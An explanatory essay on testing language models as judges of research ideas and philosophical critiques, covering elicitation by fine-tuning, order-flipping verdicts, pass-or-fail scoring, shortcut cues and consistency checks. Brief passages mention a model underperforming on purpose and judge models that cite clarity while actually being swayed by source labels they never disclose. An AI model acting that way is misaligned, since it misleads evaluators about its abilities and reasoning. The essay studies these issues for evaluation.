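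Nim, a chimpanzee who was taught sign language, is stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack grammar than the silence of untrained chimpanzees, because his training gave him a fair chance to show any capacity he had. A poor score likewise always counts against a model, but it may not count for much if the model was given only a plain prompt. If a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can tell good critiques from bad, and that half of all capable models would fail with a plain prompt, a poor score lowers the probability to one third. If the model also fails after fine-tuning that would have brought out the skill in 90% of capable models, the probability falls to about 5%, assuming the two kinds of failure are independent.

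A model judge may score poorly on a task it could do because of a vague instruction, a strict answer format or a token limit that cuts off its reasoning, as the limit did to Qwen3.8-27B on LMCA. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that extra task demands can mask what a model can do. A model may also do badly on purpose, in which case its score is weak evidence of its ability. For similar reasons, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation and diagnoses a weakness only from a pattern across many similar items.

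In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin turn the idea into a definition. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and they don't assume that models have intentions. An answer counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the answer is that the model was attempting the task. They suggest testing this by checking that the answer changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant does. If a model is adding, then replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 34 should change its answer, but replacing "what is" with "what is the sum of" should not.

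In the full definition, the attempts need to succeed reliably under at least one set of background conditions, which include the prompt and the sampling settings. A failure under one prompt therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. Under this definition, a prompt can help by getting the model to attempt the right task or by making an attempt more likely to succeed. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples work partly in the first way, and step-by-step reasoning works in the second.

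In principle, a tester can never rule out that a model has an ability, because some untried prompt might work. But we accept the same risk with Nim, and a tester can stop when the remaining options seem unlikely to help.

### Which of two research ideas worked better?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, found a large difference between a model's performance with a plain prompt and after training. They gave models available in early 2025 a research goal and descriptions of two ideas from the same conference paper, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and asked which idea had worked better. The right answer was the idea that won on more of the paper's benchmarks, rather than the one an expert preferred.

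The test set contained 1,585 human-checked pairs of ideas. At least one idea in each pair dated from after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. A search program gave the model summaries of related papers from before that date. With the best of ten prompts, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did about the same or slightly better. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs with the correct answers but no explanations, its score rose to 77.0%.

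The trained model may have relied a little on some shortcuts, but the ones the researchers tested can't explain most of its success. One shortcut would be to pick the newer idea, since the new method usually wins in a paper that introduces one. But the model was about as accurate when the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it. The researchers also had a language model propose other shortcuts, and kept 289 that they could test. On average, the trained model was right 81% of the time when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser.

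### When a flipped verdict counts as wrong

Wen and colleagues called the untrained models' results no better than random guessing. Whether that is right depends on how often the models' choices changed with the order of the ideas. The researchers asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the winner both times.

The rule is sensible for someone who wants a dependable tool, but it changes what guessing would score. A judge that knows nothing and flips on a share $f$ of the pairs gets half of the others right, so it scores

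$$\frac{1-f}{2}$$

A guesser that sticks to its choice scores 50%, one that guesses again each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first idea scores 0%. The table shows what GPT-4.1's 51.9% would mean at different flip rates.

| Pairs on which the verdict flips | Judge that knows nothing | GPT-4.1 on the pairs where it didn't flip | GPT-4.1 with half credit for flips |
|---|---|---|---|
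| 0% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| 10% | 45% | 58% | 57% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 62% |
| 30% | 35% | 74% | 67% |

If GPT-4.1 never flipped, its score of 51.9% looks like pure guessing. The 1.9 points above 50% could come from choosing the best of ten prompts, if the researchers compared the prompts on the test pairs. The standard error on 1,585 pairs is about 1.3 points, so the best of ten independent guessers would score about 51.9%. If the model flipped on 20% of the pairs, it had real skill that the rule hid.

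Wen and colleagues give only the combined score, but the flip rate was probably above zero. GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% on 600 pairs without the related papers, well below what a guesser that sticks to its choice would be expected to score. It must have either flipped on some pairs or systematically preferred the losing ideas.

Under Harding and Sharadin's test, a verdict that changes with the order in which the ideas are presented doesn't count as an attempt to compare them, because the order is irrelevant to which one worked. They would exclude such verdicts and assess the rest, though they warn against drawing conclusions when few remain.

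Part of the improvement from 51.9% to 77.0% may therefore come from the model learning to ignore the order. Suppose it flipped on 20% of the pairs before training and 5% after. With half credit for flips, its score would have risen from 62% to about 80%, a gain of 18 points instead of 25. Training would still have made it a much better judge, but estimating how much skill the plain prompt failed to reveal requires the flip rate from before training.

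### How strong is the comparison with experts?

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 language technology researchers and gave them 45 pairs, with five people judging each pair. The majority chose correctly for 22 pairs (48.9%). The trained system was right for 29 (64.4%), even though it had to choose correctly in both orders, while each expert chose only once.

The system beat the experts by only seven pairs, though the paper describes this as a large margin. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 77% for the system and from 35% to 63% for the experts. Both judged the same pairs, which could make the comparison more precise than these intervals suggest, but a lead of seven is significant at the 5% level only if there were at most nine pairs on which only one of them was right. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect about 23 such pairs.

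As a group, the experts were close to guessing. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but each expert's own vote is part of the majority, so even five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. The most accurate expert on each topic scored 60.0%, though the researchers chose those experts with hindsight, which raises the score.

A test on unpublished ideas is just as small. The system was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%, with an interval of about 47% to 78%). The result on 1,585 pairs is much better evidence that the trained system has skill, but the evidence that it beats experts is only suggestive.

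### A score far below guessing

In May 2026, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan tried the same kind of task in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They used two models with 8 billion weights each, small enough to run on one graphics card. They built their pairs from public leaderboards and trained the models on about 9,600 of them. They also counted flipped verdicts as wrong, and tested the models on pairs from other fields and on pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected.

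| Model | Own test pairs | Other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, plain prompt | 20.1% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, plain prompt with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the answers | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain prompt | 30.0% | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the answers | 56.5% | 31.2% | 41.9% |
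| GPT-5, plain prompt | 61.1% | 46.0% | not tested |

Qwen3-8B scored 2.7%, far below the 25% that a judge would get by tossing a coin for every verdict. It must have nearly always changed its verdict when the options were swapped, which means it chose mostly by position. Its score is therefore almost no evidence of what it knew about the research. The 12.7% score on StrategyQA in the 2022 study of step-by-step prompting was a similar case.

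GPT-5's score of 61.1% is easier to interpret, because guessing would be expected to score at most 50% under this rule, however consistent the guesses. GPT-5 could therefore do the task to some extent without being trained for it. However, the leaderboard results were public, so some of them may have been in its training data.

The results on other fields are less impressive than they look. The trained Qwen models gave the same verdict in both orders on more than 85% of the original test pairs. If they were equally consistent on the other fields, they would score between 43% and 50% by guessing. They scored 46% and 49%, so training may mostly have removed their position bias there. The 67.5% on the pairs from Wen and colleagues is well above what guessing would give, so training on one set of research ideas did carry over to a separate set built by a different method. Mule and colleagues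 have much weaker evidence that it carried over to other fields.

### Training a judge of arguments

Both of those tasks have recorded outcomes, but for philosophical critiques the only criterion is expert ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an August 2026 experiment on these critiques, in which researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B on the LMCA ratings, using the format in which the model immediately gives a digit from 0 to 9.

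Training moved the model's probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If the expert's rating corresponded to a 7, training penalised the model much less for favouring 6 than for favouring 2. The researchers chose this over training on the average digit alone because a model could get the average right by splitting its probability between two distant digits. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only an adapter, a comparatively small set of added weights.

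They repeated the experiment with five different splits of the data into training and test critiques. The trained model ranked the test critiques better than the original model did in all five, and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. It often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Those runs went through the training data three times, which was too few. When the researchers trained for twelve passes on one of the five divisions, the ranking error fell much further.

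| Language of the test critiques | Before training | After 3 passes | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer run trained on 262 critiques, down from 343 in the shorter one, because the researchers set some aside to check progress. It was one run on one split of the data, so the 0.053 may be due to luck. But the error fell by more than half, and ranking error doesn't depend on how a judge uses the scale, so the model did more than learn to give lower marks.

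Most of the improvement was on weak critiques. Before training, Qwen gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. After training, it gave none of them a score that high. The original model's average score for the weak model-written critiques was 0.72, so with the plain prompt it was badly wrong about an identifiable group of texts. Training on a few hundred ratings corrected the worst of these errors.

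### Does training reveal a skill or teach one?

The researchers concluded that models are "pretty under-elicited" on conceptual reasoning. This assumes that Qwen already had the skill and that training brought it out. If training taught the skill instead, the original score was a fair measure of what the original model could do. The same question arises for the hypothesis judge that Bao and colleagues trained and for the models that Lin and colleagues fitted to single experts.

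Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* why test scores can't show whether a model lacks a skill or has one that the test didn't bring out. The zero-shot score can be the same in both cases, and training can raise it in both. Someone with a few examples and little computing power may be able to bring out a hidden skill, while teaching a new one takes more information.

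Their measure adds up how much worse the model predicts each new training label than the finished model would predict labels from the same source:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's error on label $i$ just before it trains on that label, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is its average error on new items after training has finished. Both are in bits, where one bit is the error on a yes-or-no question when the model gives yes and no equal probability.

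Suppose two models start by guessing and end up right 77% of the time, with confidence that matches their accuracy. Their loss per label then falls from 1 bit to about 0.78, a drop of 0.22. If the first model reaches that level after 20 examples, its extra loss before reaching it totals 20 × 0.22, or about 4 bits. If the second improves steadily over 6,000 examples, its total is about 670 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first model probably had the skill already and the second probably had to learn it.

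*Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has a skill, a few bits in a single example can bring out much of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred numbers seem too few to hold a complicated new skill, so they more likely give access to something the model had already learned. Harding and Sharadin also regard success after very little fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability.

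By this standard, training the judge of arguments looks more like revealing an ability than teaching one. Rounded to the model's ten digits, the 262 expert ratings contain at most 870 bits, about as much as a hundred characters of plain text, which is very little from which to learn philosophy. The improvement also held when the researchers reworded the critiques. In Mandarin, the short runs gave mixed results, with two of the five divisions getting worse. But the long run roughly halved the error even though the training critiques were in English, so the model did not just learn a list of English phrases.

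But a hundred characters is enough room for a simple rule, such as "distrust polished critiques that make a sweeping claim". Such a rule would help a great deal on LMCA, where model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and it could still work after rewording and translation. The large gains on weak critiques are as consistent with this explanation as with a hidden skill. The model may instead have learned one expert's standards, since a single person supplied most of the ratings. The researchers could check for the simple rule by training only on human-written critiques and testing on model-written ones. If the improvement remained, a learned distrust of model-written prose couldn't explain it.

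The evidence from Wen and colleagues is harder to classify. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same 6,000 pairs, and its score rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. If the pairs alone could teach the skill, GPT-3.5 should have learned it too, so GPT-4.1 must have already had some ability or knowledge that GPT-3.5 lacked. The researchers suspect that it was better reasoning and more recent knowledge, since GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. In the later study, the result also depended heavily on the model's earlier training. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were the same size and trained on the same pairs, yet Qwen reached 77.1% and Llama only 56.5%.

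This doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 already had the ability to predict which idea would work. A medical student learns more from 6,000 X-rays than a law student does, but that doesn't mean the medical student could already read them. GPT-4.1 may have contained a lot of knowledge about AI methods that wasn't connected to results.

One experiment slightly favours the view that training taught the model the skill rather than drawing out one it already had. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write out its reasoning for the training pairs, kept the explanations that led to correct answers and trained the model on those. It then scored 48%, no better than before. If the model had been able to reason its way to the answer but seldom did so, we might have expected this to help. Only training on the bare answers improved its score. The model might still have had the skill beforehand in a form it couldn't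 put into words, much as the experts in the study by Lin and colleagues couldn't usefully state their own criteria.

Mule and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding correct answers. In one run, it stopped writing any reasoning partway through training, and after the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. It still reached 72.7%, so its skill at choosing between ideas evidently didn't depend on the explanations it wrote.

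The missing evidence is a learning curve showing accuracy after different amounts of training. If GPT-4.1 had reached 75% after 50 training pairs, the case for a hidden skill would be strong. If it had needed several thousand, training probably taught it most of what it used. A tester would also need to analyze the early part of the curve separately, because a model often learns the answer format first. Donoway and colleagues show that this produces a quick improvement distinct from gaining the ability. Learning to ignore the order of the options could produce the same kind of jump.

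The plain-prompt score clearly understated what someone could build from GPT-4.1 with 6,000 examples. Whether it also understated what GPT-4.1 could already do when it was tested is unresolved. For the judge of arguments, a hidden skill seems only moderately more likely as an explanation than the alternative.

### How pass-or-fail scoring hides progress

A score can also be low because the test gives no credit for being partly right. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher asked 12 models released over about three years to reproduce the same AI safety study. In that study, two programs debated which digit an image showed by revealing a few pixels at a time to a judge that could see nothing else. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave each model three attempts.

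Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, so anyone who recorded only whether the reproduction worked would have seen years of failure and then a sudden success. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-3 got lost almost immediately, GPT-3.5 could define the basic image classifier, and o1 was the first to build a real debate, in one of its three attempts. By GPT-5.6, all three attempts substantially succeeded.

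The success looks so sudden because the model has to meet all 14 requirements. If it meets each one with probability $q$, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability $q^{14}$.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | less than 0.01% |
| 70% | 9.8 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

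If a model's success rate on each requirement rises from 50% to 70%, it meets almost three more requirements on average, but its chance of meeting all of them barely changes. A rise from 90% to 99% makes complete success nearly four times as likely, even though the model meets little more than one extra requirement on average.

Tests of judgement can have the same problem. Suppose successive models rate the critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise at 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, and the test counts a rating as right only if it is within 0.1 of the experts' near-zero rating. The first three models fail, even though their ratings get much closer to the experts'. Lin and colleagues' exact-match accuracy could miss this kind of progress, while LMCA's ranking error gives partial credit. Counting flipped verdicts as wrong is also strict, because a model that leans towards the right idea but is sometimes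 swayed by the order gets the same zero as one that always picks the wrong idea.

Partial credit can also overstate what a model can do. GPT-4.1 and o3 produced reproductions that looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the debate into a cooperative game. Such a program could meet nearly every requirement and still be useless for studying debate. The example also comes from one task, and the researcher drew up the list of requirements when it was already clear what a good attempt looked like. The graded score is more useful for judging how close a model is to being able to do the task, but anyone deciding whether to rely on it today needs to know how often it succeeds completely.

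## What does a good score fail to show?

A good score shows that a model's verdicts matched the experts' on the test items, but many ways of judging can produce the same verdicts. On LMCA, for example, a model could do quite well by favouring long, human-written critiques without following the arguments.

### Length, style and authorship

Suppose that the experts' ratings correlate at 0.5 with the length of a critique. A model's ratings correlate at 0.6 with length and at 0.5 with the experts' ratings. The partial correlation estimates how much of that agreement would remain among critiques of equal length:

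$$\frac{r_{me} - r_{ml}\,r_{el}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ml}^2)(1-r_{el}^2)}} = \frac{0.5 - 0.3}{\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.75}} \approx 0.29$$

Here $m$ stands for the model, $e$ for the experts and $l$ for length. The drop from 0.5 to 0.29 doesn't prove that the model used length as a shortcut. Long critiques may be better because their writers worked harder on them, and a judge who followed every argument would then favour them too. The adjustment removes this legitimate agreement along with the effect of any shortcut, and it doesn't correct for cues that the tester didn't measure.

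Changing the cue while leaving the text alone is a cleaner test. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two answers to a question or two short stories, using 100 pairs of each. They labelled each text with a sentence about its origin, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the second 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when the label credited an expert and the other answer's source was unknown, but 44% of the time when those labels were swapped. Both models explained their choices by citing qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never mentioned the labels.

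Some of this may be sensible, since a reader who can't check an answer has a reason to trust an expert. But the verdict then depends partly on the label, and an author could exploit that by claiming to be an expert. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) used a similar method and found that closed models such as Claude and GPT-4o disclosed using such cues less often than open models did, but were no less biased.

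Even with labels removed, text can reveal whether a person or a model wrote it. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) used a model to rewrite human and AI research ideas in one style, and one of its authors checked that the human ideas kept their content. In a small test, experts then identified the source correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But the AI ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, so a reviewer who liked detail could have favoured the AI ideas without recognising them. Matching the lengths would remove this advantage, but cutting or padding a proposal may change its quality. Rewriting also can't hide differences in what people and models tend to propose.

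Another control is to score the items on which a cue suggests the wrong answer. Suppose the longer text is better in 70 of 100 pairs. The three judges in the table have the same overall accuracy.

| Judge | Longer text is better (70 pairs) | Shorter text is better (30 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer text | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Goes by length half the time and by the arguments otherwise | 85% | 35% | 70% |
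| Goes only by the arguments | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Wen and colleagues used this kind of check on their trained model. It works only for cues somebody has thought of, and the subset of pairs where the cue is misleading is often small. With 30 pairs, the standard error is about 8 percentage points. Accuracy may also drop because a good short text and a bad long one are harder to compare, rather than because the model relies on length.

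### Verdicts the model may have seen

The 2024 study of research ideas also tested models as judges. The researchers paired accepted and rejected submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, and asked the models which one the conference had accepted. With a zero-shot prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time and GPT-4o 61.1%. The reviews and decisions were public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data, just as the training data of models that score old grant applications may include which projects won funding. The researchers had rewritten the submissions as proposals, which makes the original text harder to recognise, but a model's training data may still show that a method later became popular.

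The same judge also ranked new AI-written ideas, which had no published verdicts it could have memorised. The judge and one author separately chose 49 ideas each for the study, and 17 were on both lists. There were roughly 200 distinct ideas per topic, so unrelated choices would have shared only about two. If the ranking didn't influence the author's choices, the judge had some skill that memory can't explain, but this compares it with only one person.

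Even when the expert ratings are private, a good score does not rule out that the model was trained on related material. According to Epoch AI, LMCA is available only on request, which makes it hard for a company to train on the ratings by accident. But many of the positions come from books and blogs, and models may have been trained on published replies to them. The 2025 paper by Cooper and colleagues also prints the Aunt Dahlia critiques with their ratings, so newer models may have been trained on the answers to that item.

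Items newer than the training data are a stronger control, since a model can't have memorised a verdict that didn't exist when it was trained. It can still have learned which kinds of work a field usually praises, but that is arguably part of expertise. Tests that try to detect memorised items directly can be wrong. A commenter on *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* noticed that its test listed a December 2025 paper as memorised by Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out in October 2025.

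### Mistakes that models and experts share

If experts and models both give too much credit to confident prose, controls on the model can't detect this bias, because the expert judgements used to score the model share it.

Hiding a document's source from the experts only partly prevents prejudice about AI writing. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reviewers assessed research documents without being told which were AI-written. They labelled 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers as AI-generated, so their scores could still reflect that prejudice. A second group of experts with different training can reveal the assumptions of one school of thought, but both groups may be impressed by the same irrelevant details.

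A model can also agree with experts overall while weighing criteria differently. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which model-written reviews focused more on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews did. A model with this bias will do well on a test where most of the technically valid proposals are also novel, but it will overrate a sound proposal to repeat old work. Testers can check for this by including proposals that are strong on one dimension and weak on the other.

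Another option is to test one dimension at a time. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned ICLR submissions into 1,099 proposals and used the reviewers' soundness scores as the criterion. But the reviewers judged completed papers, so some of their scores may reflect how well the work was carried out, which a proposal can't show.

### When researchers carried out the ideas

Experts can agree about an idea and still be wrong about how it will turn out. In the 2024 study, reviewers rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to each carry out one randomly assigned idea from that study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19. Each researcher spent an average of about 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Another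 58 researchers reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

The table shows the average scores out of 10 before and after the work.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

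On all four measures, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas at first but slightly lower at the end. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more, but the final differences were not significant when each idea counted once. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

Reviewers often assumed a method would work when they read the original idea, but noticed poor results, missing comparisons and high computing costs once they could see the experiments. One AI idea was appealing partly because it proposed a study with native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried out the idea used a model judge instead to save time and money. Six AI ideas had a human study replaced in this way, but excluding those ideas didn't change the conclusions.

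Luck probably explains some of the fall. The AI ideas in this sample had an average expected effectiveness score of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 in the full 2024 study. Unusually high scores tend to fall when new reviewers score the same work, so luck may explain about half a point of the 1.9-point drop, but not the other 1.4 points.

A model that had perfectly predicted the experts' first scores would have ranked the AI ideas well above the human ones, but the experts' scores for the finished projects did not support that ranking. Scores before and after the projects were carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about the AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. But the final scores were still expert opinions, though better informed, and all the ideas were for prompting projects that one person could finish in three months.

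### 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last

Funders rarely learn what the proposals they rejected would have found. In October 2026, Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, avoided this problem by trying to run every experiment that the models proposed. The study gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seven language technology papers published in August and September 2026. Each model worked on each paper once as a single researcher and once as a team of several instances. The procedure was as follows:

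1. The model read the paper, searched the literature and proposed five small experiments. For each one, it named a statistic and a threshold that the result should pass.
2. It estimated the probability that each result would pass and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were.
3. Another model instance, which saw neither the forecasts nor the ranking, wrote the code and ran the experiment.
4. The code ran again on a new machine, and three model auditors judged whether the experiment was sound and how valuable it was.

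The models proposed 415 experiments, and 412 produced a result. Model judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. In a later review, the three models that had served as auditors judged that only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of.

Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The models scored 0.192. Always predicting the pass rate from the other six papers scored 0.240, so the models' error was a fifth lower.

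That improvement doesn't show that designing an experiment gave a model special insight into it. A fresh instance of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five descriptions, forecast about as well. The proposing model's Brier score was better by 0.006, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse.

Some of the improvement may also come from a simple cue, the strictness of the test. Among the sound experiments, 45% passed when the result itself had to clear a threshold, but 22% passed when the bound of a confidence interval had to clear it. Someone who knew only how strict each type of test was could have achieved roughly a quarter of the models' improvement over a constant forecast.

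The rankings are even harder to credit to good judgement. The experiment a model ranked first was the one the auditors valued most 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick from five. But picking the experiment the model had written first worked about as well. The models' rankings did better by only 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15, so the study doesn't rule out a useful advantage.

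In 47% of cases, the model's first choice was the experiment it had written first. Models tended to begin with obvious ideas, and the auditors also ranked obvious ideas higher, so comparing the models only with random picks would have overstated how good their judgement was. Their first choices were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

Passing the threshold isn't a good measure of an experiment's value either, because a model can set an easy target. In four experiments, models tested the same hypothesis about one paper, and all three reviewers thought every result supported it. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed.

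The value ratings are the study's main weakness. They all came from models that had already seen the results, and two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested. When another model planted defects in ten experiments, the auditors caught eight and raised no false alarms on the originals. This is encouraging evidence that they can find technical faults, but it is little evidence of whether they recognise valuable research. The study had no human researchers to compare with.

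### Does matching a field show good judgement?

Another possible criterion is what other researchers go on to do. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations, although this may be a flawed measure of good research, according to the paper.

In November 2026, Zhong and colleagues made a broader comparison. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing research, using only literature published before 2026. The researchers compared these with papers that people published in the same areas from January to August 2026. They divided each idea into its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A model then judged which parts matched, and rare matches counted for more.

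The proposals reached 18% of the human level but covered only about 2% of what was in the human papers. The human level is how well the 2026 papers matched each other, which was only 11% to 14%, depending on the area. The proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations much more often than their approaches and plans.

The comparison favoured people in two ways. In most areas, each human paper could match any of thousands of others, while a typical group of AI proposals contained only 300. But groups up to 17 times larger still plateaued well below the human level. People could also read each other's work during 2026, which the models couldn't, so some human papers may have matched because their authors were responding to the same new results.

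Training on the 2026 papers didn't seem to help. The two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level, compared with 14% for the four newer ones.

Matching more of the field's ideas doesn't necessarily show better judgement. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings, an average of 22.5 out of 100 compared with 38.5 across all the models. This may be because vague proposals are easier to match.

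Failing to match the field isn't a reliable sign of a bad idea. Zhong and colleagues argue that the AI proposals without a human counterpart were weaker ideas, not overlooked opportunities. Reviewers rated their expected success at 46.6 on average, compared with 54.2 for AI proposals that had a match. But the two groups' overall ratings were almost equal, at 37.9 and 39.2, and human papers without a match scored slightly higher on expected success than those with one, at 72.4 and 69.0.

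IdeaTaste measures how well models anticipate where a field will go, which is useful but different from knowing which research is worth doing. Fields follow fashions and funding, and a good researcher sometimes sees what everyone else has missed. IdeaTaste also tests models as writers, which may not show how well they judge. In Ideation Arena, the model that ranked first as a writer ranked ninth as a judge.

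### Probabilities that can't all be right

A tester can also look for contradictions among a model's own answers, without needing expert ratings or waiting for outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) builds each check from related questions and a constraint that any correct set of answers must meet. Cooper and colleagues generated nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types, for their ACCoRD benchmark. Some concern probabilities, and others concern the order of a model's preferences.

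In an invented example, A is the claim that someone will build a conscious AI system by 2050. B is the claim that most philosophers in 2050 will believe that such a system exists. One instance of a model gives A a probability of 0.30, and another gives "A and B" a probability of 0.40. If A is true, B must be either true or false, so the probability of A without B would have to be

$$P(A \text{ and not } B) = P(A) - P(A \text{ and } B) = 0.30 - 0.40 = -0.10$$

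A probability can't be negative, so at least one answer is wrong. Whatever the correct probabilities are, the errors in the two answers must add up to at least 0.10.

Someone who bet at these odds would always lose money. They would pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A and B are both true, and charge 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is true. They lose 10 cents if both claims are true, because the payouts cancel out, or if A is false, because neither ticket pays. If A is true and B is false, they lose $1.10.

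A small violation may only be noise. Suppose a model's answers average 0.50 for A and 0.48 for "A and B", but each answer varies with a standard deviation of 0.05. The averages are consistent, yet a single pair of answers would put "A and B" above A about 39% of the time. Asking several times and comparing the averages can distinguish noise from a stable contradiction.

Consistency is necessary for sound judgement because correct probabilities always meet these constraints, but it isn't sufficient because wrong probabilities can meet them too. In the Aunt Dahlia case, a model might give a probability of 0.1 that premise 1 is purely descriptive and 0.9 that the critique of premise 1 succeeds. These answers are consistent with each other, but both are badly wrong. Adding more constraints would catch more contradictions, but a model whose answers were wrong but coherent could still pass them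 all.

### From the test to real work

A test result applies most directly to similar items, judged by similar experts with the same rubric. For example, Baig and colleagues' benchmark of AI safety proposals includes only pairs on which a researcher had a strong and confident preference. Before discussion, researchers had agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A funder also has to decide the close cases that the benchmark left out.

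Claude Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Since its overall accuracy was 60%, it must have been right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but a funder comparing responses to a single call would face this kind of choice. One model wrote all the proposals, so the judges could not use authorship as a cue, but the score does not show how well they would do on proposals written by people.

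A good score can also mislead when good items are rarer in practice than in the test. Suppose a model accepts 90% of good critiques and 10% of bad ones. If half the critiques in a test are good, 90% of those it accepts will be good. If only 5% of the critiques an editor receives are good, the model will accept 45 good ones and 95 bad ones out of every thousand. Only 32% of the accepted critiques will then be good, even though the model accepts good and bad critiques at the same rates as before.

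Other experts may also want a model to judge by different criteria. The same researcher rated nearly all the LMCA critiques, and the rubric gives no credit for appeals to authority. That makes sense for judging philosophical arguments, but someone deciding which medical advice to follow may reasonably care what most doctors think. Even with the same experts and rubric, people may write differently once they know a model is judging their work. If long critiques get better scores, writers will lengthen weak ones, and length will stop being a sign of quality.

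An editor can check a model on the submissions they receive by having experts rate a random sample without seeing the model's scores. The sample must include submissions that the model would reject, or the editor won't find out which good ones it misses. If only 5% of submissions are good, a sample of 100 will contain about five good ones. A sample that size can show that a model accepts far too much, but five good submissions are too few to measure how often it rejects good work.
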